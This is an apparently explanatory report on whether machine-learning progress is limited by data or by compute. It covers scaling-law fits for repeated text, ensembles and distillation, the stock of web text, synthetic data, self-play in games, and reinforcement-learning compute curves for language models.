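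Since a larger model reduces undercapacity but increases overfitting, the formula implies a best model size for any fixed data set. Beyond that size, the loss rises even with unlimited compute.

Besides the story models, Bryant and Liu ran experiments on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in 100 categories (CIFAR-100), and simulations of fluid seeping through a porous material (Darcy flow). The four sets of experiments together used about 206 chip-hours and 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly as much arithmetic as Kim and colleagues' single 300-million-parameter model. The next table shows how much each term contributes to h, calculated from the fitted constants at the middle of each grid of runs (the geometric mean of the sizes tried).

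| Experiment | Middle of the grid | Undercapacity | Undertraining | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 515 images, 116 epochs | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Photographs | 6,310 images, 266 epochs | 8% | 3% | 88% |
| Fluid flow | 310 simulations, 135 epochs | 19% | 26% | 55% |
| Stories | 2.2 million tokens, 25 epochs | 31% | 33% | 37% |

These shares describe one point in each grid and don't support general conclusions about, for example, photographs. The digit models look so short of data because the middle run used only 515 of the 60,000 available images.

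For the stories, all three shortages matter about equally. Starting from the middle of that grid, where the model has 3.2 million parameters, the fitted formula implies that doubling either the training length or the amount of distinct text lowers the loss by 0.13, and doubling the model size lowers it by 0.10. Doubling the training length or the model size also doubles the compute. Doubling the distinct text takes no extra compute but requires another 2.2 million tokens. The entire run would take about three seconds on the chip from the earlier examples, so unless the text is free, it is better to buy more compute. This conclusion depends on prices, which the shares leave out.

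To test the formula's predictions, Bryant and Liu fitted it to their own four experiments and to five published collections of language-model runs. On each of these nine data sets, they compared it with five other formulas in two held-out tests. Their formula had the lowest median error in 16 of the 18 tests. In those 16, the best competitor's error was typically about 1.5 times as large.

Bryant and Liu's method lost twice, on the digits when predicting runs with more data and on the stories when predicting runs with more compute. On the stories, its predictions were typically off by about 20%, against about 8% for the best competitor, an earlier formula for repeated data by Muennighoff and colleagues. That error matters because a developer with little text and spare compute would want this prediction. Bryant and Liu also ran the comparison themselves, and one of the nine data sets was so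 small that each test had only four runs to predict.

Prediction errors limit how small a difference such a fit can detect. On the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, the new formula was off by about 0.8% when predicting the runs with the most compute, and the Chinchilla law by 2.3%. At a loss near 2, an error of 0.8% is about 0.016. In the Chinchilla example, the losses with growing text and frozen text differ by only 0.008 at 10 times the compute and by 0.023 at 100 times. Errors in two predictions from the same fit partly cancel, so the comparison is somewhat more reliable than these figures suggest, but the difference at 10 times the compute is still too small to justify a large purchase.

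### The best budget as data gets dearer

A developer who has a fitted formula and knows the prices of data and compute can work out the best way to divide a budget. Bryant and Liu write the total cost as the price per distinct example times D, plus the price per FLOP times the compute. At the best division, an extra dollar lowers the loss by the same amount whether it is spent on a larger model, longer training or more data. Otherwise, moving money to the option that lowers the loss most would improve the result.

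The example is a language model with a fixed budget that would buy about 10²² FLOP if spent entirely on compute. The first column gives the price of one distinct token divided by the price of one FLOP, so 10¹⁰ means a distinct token costs as much as ten billion FLOP.

| Price of a token relative to a FLOP | Parameters | Distinct tokens | Epochs | Loss | Share spent on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
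| 0 (free data) | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 2.14 | 0% |
| 10¹⁰ ("web tokens") | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 2.14 | 12% |
| 10¹² ("licensed corpora") | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 2.30 | 63% |
| 10¹³ ("expert / sim") | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 2.66 | 86% |

Between the second row and the last, data becomes 1,000 times more expensive relative to compute, and its share of the best budget rises from 12% to 86%. The developer spends seven times as much on data and gets about 140 times less of it. To compensate, the developer uses a model about a twentieth of the size and trains it on the same tokens more than a thousand times, but the loss is still much worse.

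Every row of the table shows the best split of the budget between data and compute, so the next dollar achieves as much on one as on the other. A high data share therefore doesn't make a task data-limited. The task is data-limited for a developer who spends a smaller share on data than the table shows. For example, a developer who faces the prices in the last row and puts only 12% of the budget into data would gain from moving money out of compute.

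Bryant and Liu calculated the percentages rather than measuring them, and they chose the constants of the overfitting term (c = 2,000, γ = 0.5, δ = 1) so that overfitting would matter at the scale of language models. Their own fit to the stories gave γ = 0.03 and δ = 0.48. The other two exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, are the rounded values that Hoffmann and colleagues published, one of which Besiroglu and colleagues corrected. The general shift towards less data and more epochs follows from the shape of the formula, but other constants would give different percentages.

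The labels in the first column are also imprecise. If the chip from the earlier examples rents for $2 an hour (an invented price), a ratio of 10¹³ equals about $14 per million tokens. A million tokens is about 800,000 words, and no expert would write that much for $14, so expert work belongs far below the last row of the table, where data is even more expensive.

A developer who already owns some data can use the same method by adding the data's value to the budget and finding the best division as if starting with no data. Bryant and Liu show that this works as long as the best division includes at least as much data as the developer already owns. Other complications are harder to include in the formula. A small model cannot keep a large group of chips busy, so the real price of a FLOP depends on model size. The formula also ignores the chips' memory, although *Unifying Data, Memory, and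 Compute Efficiency in LLM training* reports that memory is often the main limit when developers adapt an existing model.

### How a fit goes wrong

Poorly chosen training settings can make a task look short of data when it is not. Too little weight decay had this effect on Kim and colleagues' larger models. Bryant and Liu used one standard weight decay for all their story models and none for their digit models, so their overfitting terms reflect those settings as well as the data. They acknowledge that the constants depend on such choices. A loss that rises as the model grows or trains for longer is the warning sign. Before buying data, a developer should repeat a few of the runs that show this rise with stronger weight decay, and fit the formula again if the rise disappears.

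The opposite mistake happened on a large scale after 2020. Kaplan and colleagues published the first widely used scaling law for language models and concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but add only 1.8 times as much text. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, one cause was the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule, designed for 130 billion tokens, for every run and read off losses partway through. A model measured while its learning rate is still high does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. Many developers followed the advice and trained ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann and colleagues showed the error by comparing two models directly at 10²¹ FLOP. The model with 2.8 billion parameters beat the one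 with 4.7 billion, which was close to the best size under the older law.

A formula can also fail outside the range of the runs used to fit it. Chinchilla is more than four times larger than any model in the fit, so every row of the worked example is an extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues found that their results curved slightly. When they fitted straight lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs, the lines gave different sizes for larger models. Anyone with enough runs can repeat this check, and if the lines differ, the formula should not be trusted far beyond the largest run.

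A formula that fits better within the fitted range may be hardly more accurate far outside it. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla law's error on one public set of runs rose from 0.77 within the fitted range to 2.46 far outside it. The paper's own formula reduced the error within the range to 0.41, but its error far outside was still 2.32. The fit also depends on the kind of data. Hoffmann and colleagues found slightly different exponents for computer code than for web text, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which the optimal number of tokens per parameter was lower for better data. A developer who changes the data set should therefore fit the formula again.

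Counting repeated data as new is an easier mistake to make. Suppose a developer trains on 140 billion tokens for ten epochs and enters D as 1.4 trillion in the Chinchilla law. The formula then gives the loss for a data set ten times larger than the real one. The measured loss will be higher than predicted, and the gap will grow with the number of epochs. In the refits by Bryant and Liu, the Chinchilla law's typical error was about 20% on the one published collection with repeated data, even on the runs used for the fit. On the four collections without repeats, it was between 1% and 6%.

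Bryant and Liu's formula avoids this confusion only if the runs vary the amount of distinct data and the training length separately. In the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues, the two are always equal, so a fit to those runs cannot separate undertraining from overfitting. It attributes 64% of h to overfitting at the middle of the grid, although the models hardly ever saw the same text twice. A reader who took this at face value would conclude that the models urgently needed more distinct text. The problem is visible in the confidence intervals. The interval for the exponent δ runs from 0.08 to 5.1, which is too wide to support any diagnosis.

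A fitted formula can predict loss correctly and still be a poor guide to the skill the developer wants. In one comparison, Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 collections of text, including one of mathematics problems. But it did worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and no better on two others. Chance may explain some of these results. The two models also produced nearly the same amount of toxic language, despite the difference in loss. A developer can check for this problem by testing the small models on the skill itself and plotting the scores against the loss. If the scores stay flat while the loss falls, the formula cannot show whether data or compute limits that skill. These formulas also describe learning by imitation, and reinforcement learning needs separate curves.

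## Text generation: what computing power buys when the text is fixed

Chinchilla was compute-limited whatever the price of text. Language models have grown a great deal since then, while the supply of human writing has hardly grown. Whether text generation has become data-limited depends on how much usable text is left and how far a developer can lower the loss by using more compute on the same text.

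### How much text is left

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind most open training sets, holds about 130 trillion. The whole web, including pages that search engines don't index, may hold 3,100 trillion.

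Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from other groups' filtering experiments that, after removing duplicates, developers can use 10% to 40% of web text without much loss of performance. That is 50 to 200 trillion tokens on the central estimate. Because a model can learn from the same text several times, the researchers then multiplied the stock by up to five to get an "effective" stock of about 300 trillion tokens. Construction Physics quotes this figure as the amount of good, accessible text, but the figure counts the same pages more than once.

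It is harder to find out how much of this text the best models already use. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training sets contained about 15 trillion tokens, a thirtieth of the indexed web. Frontier laboratories have since stopped reporting even their models' parameter counts, according to the *Research and Development* chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index.

Outsiders can still estimate the amount of text from the compute. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a training run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) would use about 41 trillion tokens. The true figure is lower if much of the compute went into reinforcement learning, and higher if xAI trained a smaller model on more text to save inference compute. Meta trained one version of Llama 3 at about ten times the usual ratio, at which the same compute would use about 130 trillion tokens. The largest known run may therefore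 have used a fifth of the good text or nearly all of it.

In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 the same group moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. They postponed it because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to train models better than hand-picked collections, which made the stock of text about five times larger, and repeating text during training multiplied it by another two to five. Training smaller models on extra text brings the date forward to 2027 if developers use five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, and to 2025 if they use a hundred times.

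The 2028 date assumes a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's. Training runs would take just under three years to reach that size if they grew fivefold annually, so 2028 now looks slightly early for developers who keep to the usual ratio.

Progress would not stop on that date, because developers could keep enlarging their models. In a simple calculation by Villalobos and colleagues, enlarging models while the amount of text stays fixed can reduce the loss by as much as increasing compute up to a hundredfold while the text also grows. After that, the loss levels off. The corrected Chinchilla formula gave an equivalent compute increase of about sixtyfold in the example with 1.4 trillion tokens. Neither calculation accounts for overfitting.

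### Repeating the text

The simplest thing to do with fixed text is to train on it again. In the models Muennighoff and colleagues tested in 2023, up to four passes through the text were nearly as good as the same amount of new text, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, but further passes quickly became less useful. A developer could therefore manage with about a quarter of the text. Muennighoff and colleagues also estimated that repetition can make a data set worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues capped this multiple at five in their forecast because reaching 15 takes an impractical number of passes.

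Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) used the customary weight decay of 0.1 and fitted a formula in which more repetition always helps a little, though in practice it eventually does harm. According to Kim and colleagues, they acknowledged this and left most of the overfitted runs out of the fit. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) modelled the harm by adding an overfitting penalty to the predicted loss. Their law implies that after a certain number of epochs, a developer should stop repeating the text and use the remaining compute for a larger model. Doing so improved results in their tests.

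### Unlimited compute and 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues went much further than four epochs. As a baseline, they trained on their 200 million tokens with the customary weight decay and searched for the best number of epochs and model size, reaching a lowest loss of 3.75. They then estimated how low other methods could bring the loss with unlimited compute, and how much text the baseline would need to match those losses.

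| Method | Loss | Text the baseline would need |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| One ever-larger model, with tuned weight decay | 3.43 | 460 million |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34, or 3.27 after tuning | – |
| Ever more and ever-larger models | 3.17 | 1.03 billion |

A loss of 3.75 corresponds to giving the true next token a probability of about 1 in 43, and a loss of 3.17 to about 1 in 24.

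The first improvement came from stronger weight decay. The best setting was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, while most developers use 0.1. With these settings, each doubling of the model's size roughly halved the gap between its loss and the floor of 3.43. In the Chinchilla law, a doubling removes only about a fifth of the loss due to limited size.

The second improvement came from averaging the predictions of several copies of a model (an ensemble), each trained from different random starting values and with the text in a different order. Three copies with 300 million parameters each did better than the single-model floor of 3.43. One explanation, from a theory that Kim and colleagues cite, is that text contains many overlapping clues to what comes next. A single model tends to learn only some of them, and separately trained models learn different ones.

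The best settings for a large ensemble differed from those for a single model. Training each copy for more epochs with less weight decay made the copies overfit more, but it lowered the ensemble's estimated floor from 3.34 to 3.27. Making the copies larger as well lowered it to 3.17. The headline result, that the combined method needs 5.17 times less text than the baseline, comes from this last estimate.

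That figure depends on two extrapolations, one to infinitely many models and another to infinitely large ones. The best ensemble the researchers actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and it matched the baseline trained on 3.75 times as much text. The best single model matched the baseline trained on 2.09 times as much.

Whether this is a good use of money depends on the price of text. Training the five models for 16 epochs takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 93 hours on the chip from the earlier examples. At the invented rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $190, and it replaces 550 million tokens of new text. A developer should therefore train the ensemble if text costs more than about 34 cents per million tokens, and buy text if it costs less. (This leaves out the cost of finding good settings and of training on the extra text.)

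An ensemble also takes more computing power to use than a single model, because every model in it has to process every request. Kim and colleagues avoided this by distillation, in which one model learns from the output of others. They generated text with an ensemble of eight models, without any prompt, mixed it with the 200 million real tokens, and trained a new model of 300 million parameters on the mixture. The loss was 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size, 3.32 for the ensemble, and 3.36 for the distilled model. The distilled model thus kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of the inference compute.

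The lower losses came with better scores on other tests. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, the best ensemble scored 9% higher on average than the best model with ordinary weight decay. The researchers did not use these questions until they had chosen their methods.

Kim and colleagues also tried the approach on an existing model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, by training it further on mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight models using 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly more than the 39.2% that one model reached with all 73 billion tokens. They count this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data, but the comparison favors the ensemble because the 73-billion-token model used the original training settings. Changing one setting, the number of examples processed between updates to the model, raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to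 34.5% before any repetition or averaging. The 73-billion-token model was not retrained with that change. Stronger weight decay, which was important for new models, did not help here.

### Does fixed text have a best model size?

In Bryant and Liu's formula, every fixed data set has a best model size. For the full set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they found that this was about 250,000 parameters. In the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted, the loss keeps falling as the model grows, so there is no best size. A developer with plenty of compute and little text would want to know which is right.

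Bryant and Liu used the same training settings for every model size in an experiment, while Kim and colleagues searched for the best learning rate, number of epochs and weight decay at each size. When Kim and colleagues kept weight decay at 0.1, their models also got worse beyond a certain size. They had still tuned the number of epochs, so training for too long does not explain this result. It does not explain the result on the digits either, because Bryant and Liu recorded the lowest loss that each model reached at any point in its training. The likelier cause is weak regularisation, meaning too little use of methods, such as weight decay, that discourage memorising.

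Better training settings change the constants in Bryant and Liu's formula but not its shape. If overfitting grows with model size at all, the loss must eventually rise, and better settings can only delay that.

The results of Lovelace and colleagues are compatible with postponement. A weight decay of 1.0 reduced the coefficient of their overfitting penalty by about 70% but did not eliminate it. The same reduction in Bryant and Liu's overfitting term, with the exponents from their language-model example, would make the best model about four times larger. The two penalties have different formulas, so this is only an indication. Kim and colleagues used stronger weight decay for larger models, up to 3.2, which might have reduced the penalty further.

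Newer experiments support Kim and colleagues, at least up to the sizes tested. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models on only 100 million tokens and retuned the settings for each model size. The loss fell from 3.42 with 257 million parameters to 3.35 with 1.4 billion. The larger model had 14 parameters per token, twice as many as in the earlier study.

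They also found that cutting the training text from 400 million tokens to 100 million raised the loss more for larger models, whereas the Chinchilla law predicts the same increase at every model size. A larger model can therefore have a lower loss than a smaller one and still gain more from extra text. Xu and colleagues proposed a formula, SoftQ, that links model size and the amount of text. It predicted losses better than the Chinchilla law and two other formulas, on their own runs and on those of Kim and colleagues.

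Settling the disagreement would require training much larger models on the same 200 million tokens, with new settings for each size, to see whether the loss starts to rise. Training a model with 14 billion parameters for eight epochs would take about as much compute as the ensemble of five. Noise is a harder problem, because Kim and colleagues' curve predicts an improvement of only about 0.03 between 1.4 and 14 billion parameters, while their estimates of the floor varied by up to 0.02 between repeats with different random starts. The test would therefore need several runs at each size.

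A check that takes less computing power is to fit Bryant and Liu's formula to Kim and colleagues' published runs. If the exponent γ were close to zero, overfitting would no longer grow with model size under tuned settings. Those runs cover only four model sizes, so the estimate would be rough. A developer who cannot retune at every size should meanwhile expect Bryant and Liu's prediction to hold and look for the best model size.

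### Hiding words from the model

Xu and colleagues tested another regularisation method, in which the model trains on each passage twice, first on the complete text and then on a copy with randomly chosen tokens blanked out. It has to predict the next token in both. The model cannot rely on one telltale name or phrase to recall a memorised passage, because that phrase may be missing.

With strong weight decay already in place, the blanks lowered the loss by about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. The method lowered the loss at every model size and with each of five random starts. It also helped on a data set of mostly computer code, even with settings chosen on ordinary text. The researchers estimate that the gain is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. Processing every passage twice roughly doubles the compute per epoch, so the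 method makes sense only when text is scarcer than compute.

The idea of blanks comes from diffusion language models. A standard language model predicts each token from the ones before it, whereas a diffusion model learns to fill in blanks anywhere in a passage, using the text on both sides. In 2025, two research groups reported that diffusion models do better than standard ones when text is scarce and the models are trained on it many times. That would have made the choice of model type another way to save data.

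Xu and colleagues reproduced this advantage, then largely removed it with stronger weight decay. In models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, the customary weight decay gave a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the standard model. Strong weight decay lowered these losses to 3.48 and 3.42. The two types were also about equal at 140 and 664 million parameters. The earlier studies had used a weight decay of 0.1 for both types, which did little to keep the standard models from overfitting.

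This does not prove that standard models are better. A diffusion model's loss is an upper limit on its prediction error, so the true error may be lower than 3.48. The researchers also used the standard models' strong weight decay for the diffusion models without retuning the diffusion models' other settings. But when text was limited, changing one number in a standard model helped more than switching to a diffusion model.

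### Text that a program or a model writes

Compute can also produce additional text. One approach, called pre-pretraining, first trains a model on artificial sequences that a program can generate in unlimited amounts, such as correctly nested brackets or the successive states of a grid of symbols that changes by a fixed rule. The aim is for the model to learn general skills, such as keeping track of what came much earlier in a sequence, so that it then needs less human text.

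The experiments in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* give little support to this hope. With 100 million tokens of human text and a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP, models that used 1%, 5% or 10% of the compute on artificial sequences never had a lower loss on human text than models that used it all on repeating the text. By the usual approximation, the budget allowed only two to three epochs, and in that range repeated text is almost as useful as new text. Artificial sequences might compare better when the alternative is a twentieth epoch instead of a third.

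When the researchers added the artificial sequences on top of a full run on human text, the sequences helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text but not with 1 billion. Part of the gain in an earlier study also depended on how that study had set the model's random starting values. Better starting values improved the model without pre-pretraining more than the one with it, which closed the gap. The models forgot much of what they had learned from the artificial sequences once they moved on to human text. Mixing the two throughout training prevented the forgetting but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of human text.

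Text written by a language model is closer to what the next model has to learn, but training on it can make a model worse, a problem known as model collapse. A model trained only on such text inherits the mistakes in it and has nothing to correct them with.

Kim and colleagues avoided collapse by keeping the real text in the mixture. In one experiment, a model with 300 million parameters generated the extra text for a new model of the same size. The new model did clearly better than its teacher and about matched the single-model floor. This is surprising because the generated text contained no information beyond the original 200 million tokens. The new model improved possibly because it combined what its teacher had learned from the text with what it learned itself, much as an ensemble of two models would. The gain came from better use of the existing data, so it has a limit.

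Generated text can add something new if a larger model writes it or if somebody can check it. Epoch AI argues that checking an answer is often easier than producing it, so a developer can generate many candidates and keep the good ones. For ordinary prose, a person or another model would have to do the checking, and the benefit of generating more candidates levels off when the checker makes mistakes.

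Epoch AI also estimated how much compute it would take to train a model entirely on generated text. Suppose the new model has ten times the training compute of the model that generates the text. Step-by-step reasoning can raise the quality of the generator's output to the new model's level, using about ten times the normal compute per token. A model uses about two operations per parameter to process a token, so each finished token takes about 20 operations per generator parameter. The new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, and training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which is about 19 operations per generator parameter. Generating the text would therefore take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the total. Epoch AI calls this estimate very speculative, since nobody had shown that the technique works for pre-training at the frontier.

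Two years later, Stanford HAI still finds that synthetic data is not replacing real data in pre-training. It sees more promise in better data quality and in techniques applied after pre-training.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

If a fivefold saving in training text held at the frontier, it would offset about two years of growth in the best amount of text to train on, which rises roughly 2.2 times a year when compute grows fivefold a year. The evidence for such a saving at that scale is thin. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the curves for all their methods fell at nearly the same rate. If this continued, the saving would stay constant at any data set size. But each curve rests on four points, most of the points are extrapolations, and a training set of 15 trillion tokens is over 9,000 times the size of the largest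 one they tried.

Other results suggest that these gains may not hold at larger scales. Qin and colleagues found that tokens made by repeating, paraphrasing or distilling a data set become less effective as scale increases. The benefit of added pre-pretraining disappeared between 100 million and 1 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues measured their 1.3-fold saving only at 200 to 400 million.

Even if the saving holds, no one could yet supply the compute needed to get all of it. Each model in the ensemble of five had seven parameters per token and trained for 16 epochs. With 15 trillion tokens, the same proportions would require five models of 105 trillion parameters each and about 7.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 1,500 times the compute used to train Grok 4. A single model in the proportions of the 300-million-parameter one would still take about 65 times Grok 4's compute. A frontier laboratory that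 ran out of new text could therefore keep benefiting from more compute for several years, and text generation at that scale is better described as limited by both data and compute than by data alone.

A test at 100 billion tokens is feasible. Training the full ensemble would take about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifteenth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and finding good settings would require additional smaller runs. The measured savings already apply to developers who have only a few hundred million tokens of text in total, as may be the case for a small language or a specialised field. For them, using stronger weight decay and training a few extra copies of the model may cost less than commissioning new text.

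## Games, mathematics and code: practice that a program can generate and score

The rules of chess determine who won, so a developer who has programmed them can use computing power to generate as many scored games as the budget allows. Mathematics and programming come close to this because a program can check an answer, but people still supply most of the questions. A language model can also write training text for its successor, but a person or another model has to judge it.

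### How self-play turns compute into data

Go went from human data to computer-generated data within about two years. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, Go is so subtle that no scientist found good rules of thumb for a program to follow. AlphaGo, from the laboratory DeepMind, first learned from databases of games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and to shogi, or Japanese chess. Their program, AlphaZero, had no knowledge of a game except its rules. It starts with random parameters and repeats four steps:

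1. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the final result.
2. Before each move, a search program explores possible continuations. It prefers moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often. How often it visited each move gives a second set of probabilities, π.
3. The program chooses moves for both sides using π until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.
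4. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that v moves closer to z and p moves closer to π. The next games use the adjusted network.

The loss that the algorithm reduces in the fourth step is

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The third penalises large parameters θ, much as weight decay does in language models.

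The search chooses better moves than the network alone because it applies the network to many later positions, where the outcome is often easier to judge. When a line of play reaches the end of the game, the rules determine its true result. Training then brings the network's first guess closer to what the search found, so the next search starts from a better guess.

Most of AlphaZero's computing power went into playing games. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Training used 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions, none of them from a human game. AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training. The fully trained version then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. The two programs ran on different hardware, so the match doesn't show which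 uses computing power better.

Chess and Go programs can generate more data by playing another game, so the price of data in the inequality that separates data-limited from compute-limited tasks is just the price of the computing needed to play. Both games are therefore compute-limited almost by definition. A developer still has to decide how much computing to use for playing, for training, and for searching during real games.

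### Trading training compute for search in Hex

Jones (2021) studied that last choice with AlphaZero agents that play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain of stones. Hex can be played on boards of any size, so he could vary both the difficulty of the problem and the size of the model. He found that the performance achievable with a fixed amount of compute falls predictably as the board grows. Researchers can therefore use experiments on small boards to predict the results of experiments on larger boards, which need more compute.

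Jones measured strength by Elo rating, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), ratings in Jones's experiments rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, at the same rate on every board size. If tenfold compute adds k points, an agent's odds against a fixed opponent grow as compute to the power k/400. For example, with a hypothetical k of 400, doubling the compute would double the odds. The paper also cites Neumann and Gros, who found similar curves for Connect Four and Pentago. Both players see the whole board in all these games, so the curves may not apply to games with hidden information.

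Jones also found that training compute and inference compute can replace each other at a steady rate. Using ten times as much training compute cuts the inference compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15. This adds nine times the original training compute and saves 14/15 of the inference compute, so it reduces total compute only if the agent plays enough that its inference would otherwise use more than about 9.6 times the original training compute.

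### Games where free practice is not enough

A program can have unlimited practice in a simulator and still not encounter what it needs to learn. StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players manage an economy and command hundreds of units in real time, seeing only part of the map. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a player has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. Their program, AlphaStar, started by learning from human replays.

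A game-playing program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it starts building aircraft and uses them badly. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to hit on a precise sequence of instructions over thousands of steps by chance. Human players have already found such strategies, so replays of their games contain examples that random practice would be very unlikely to produce.

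AlphaStar first learned to imitate the replays. DeepMind (2019) reported that an early version trained only this way beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games. The later version by Vinyals and colleagues ranked above 84% of human players after imitation alone, and above 99.8% after reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the agents were penalized for straying from the imitating model, and some were also rewarded for following a strategy sampled from human games. The researchers found the human data was important in tests on one map and one match-up.

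Self-play in StarCraft can also go in circles, with strategy A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. To avoid this, the researchers trained a league of 12 agents, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Each agent used 32 chips for 44 days, or about 46 chip-years in total for the league. StarCraft thus needed both a lot of computing power and a stock of human games. The replays cost little because people had already played those games for fun, so a task can depend on human data even when that data is cheap.

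Researchers had been improving scores on Atari video games by letting programs play for longer. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) calculates that the usual 200 million frames equal 38.5 days of continuous play, and that some record-setting programs used 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years. Practice is scarcer for a physical robot, which can't run through those years quickly as a simulator can.

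*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learned from only two hours of play. Across 26 games, its average score was 1.90 times the human score, and its median was 1.16 in the paper's text and 1.09 in its table. Results varied widely between games, and EfficientZero beat the human in only 14 of them. DQN, an older program, had a higher average (2.20) but a lower median (0.96) after 500 times as much play. EfficientZero's predecessor, MuZero, had a median of just 0.23 after two hours of play, so most of the improvement over MuZero came from a better algorithm. EfficientZero learns a model of the game and searches in it, which replaces some play with computation. A similar reduction in the practice needed would be valuable for robot hands, which lack a good simulator.

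### Problems that people write and programs check

For mathematics, the verifier compares a model's final answer with the known one. For code, it runs tests. The language model then practises much as AlphaZero does, but a fixed list of problems becomes too easy as the model improves, whereas AlphaZero's games stay challenging because its opponent improves along with it.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. At each training step, a model with 8 billion parameters received 48 mathematics problems and made 16 attempts at each. In the simplest version of such a scheme, a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The algorithm then subtracts the average reward for the problem from each attempt's reward. If four of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt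 counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. This makes the model more likely to repeat what worked.

If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the difference is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from the problem. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time produces 16 failures in 85% of cases, and one that it solves 95% of the time produces 16 successes in 44% of cases. The useful problems are therefore those the model solves sometimes but not always. As the model improves, easy problems stop contributing and some hard ones become useful, so a developer needs more problems of suitable difficulty for the current model.

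Reusing problems works better in this kind of training than repeating text does in pre-training. Khatri and colleagues used 53,000 problems and set aside 1,000 of them for testing. Their longest run had 7,400 steps. It used more than 48 problems per step, but even 48 would amount to about seven passes through the training problems and more than 100 attempts per problem. The success rate on the held-out problems was still rising as predicted. The model makes new attempts on each pass, so it doesn't train on the same solutions again.

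But when each training step used few problems, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while scores on held-out problems of the same kind kept rising. Larger batches avoided this. A developer who tests only on held-out problems from the training collection could therefore miss the point at which reusing problems stops improving performance on other kinds of problems.

### A ceiling, a midpoint and a slope

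Khatri and colleagues fitted the success rate R to an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The ceiling A is the success rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain. A higher exponent B makes the curve steeper around this midpoint. The curve assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so A is the counterpart of the loss floor in pre-training.

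The table shows the formula's results for two values of B that the researchers measured. The higher value is for their final recipe, ScaleRL, and the lower is for the same recipe with an older loss formula.

| Compute spent | Share of the possible gain, B = 1.77 | Share of the possible gain, B = 2.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of C_mid | 23% | 20% |
| C_mid | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × C_mid | 77% | 80% |
| 4 × C_mid | 92% | 94% |
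| 10 × C_mid | 98% | 99% |

With the steeper curve, doubling the compute from the midpoint adds 30% of the possible gain, the next doubling adds 14%, and the one after that adds about 4%. So a model can go from compute-limited to nearly saturated within one or two doublings.

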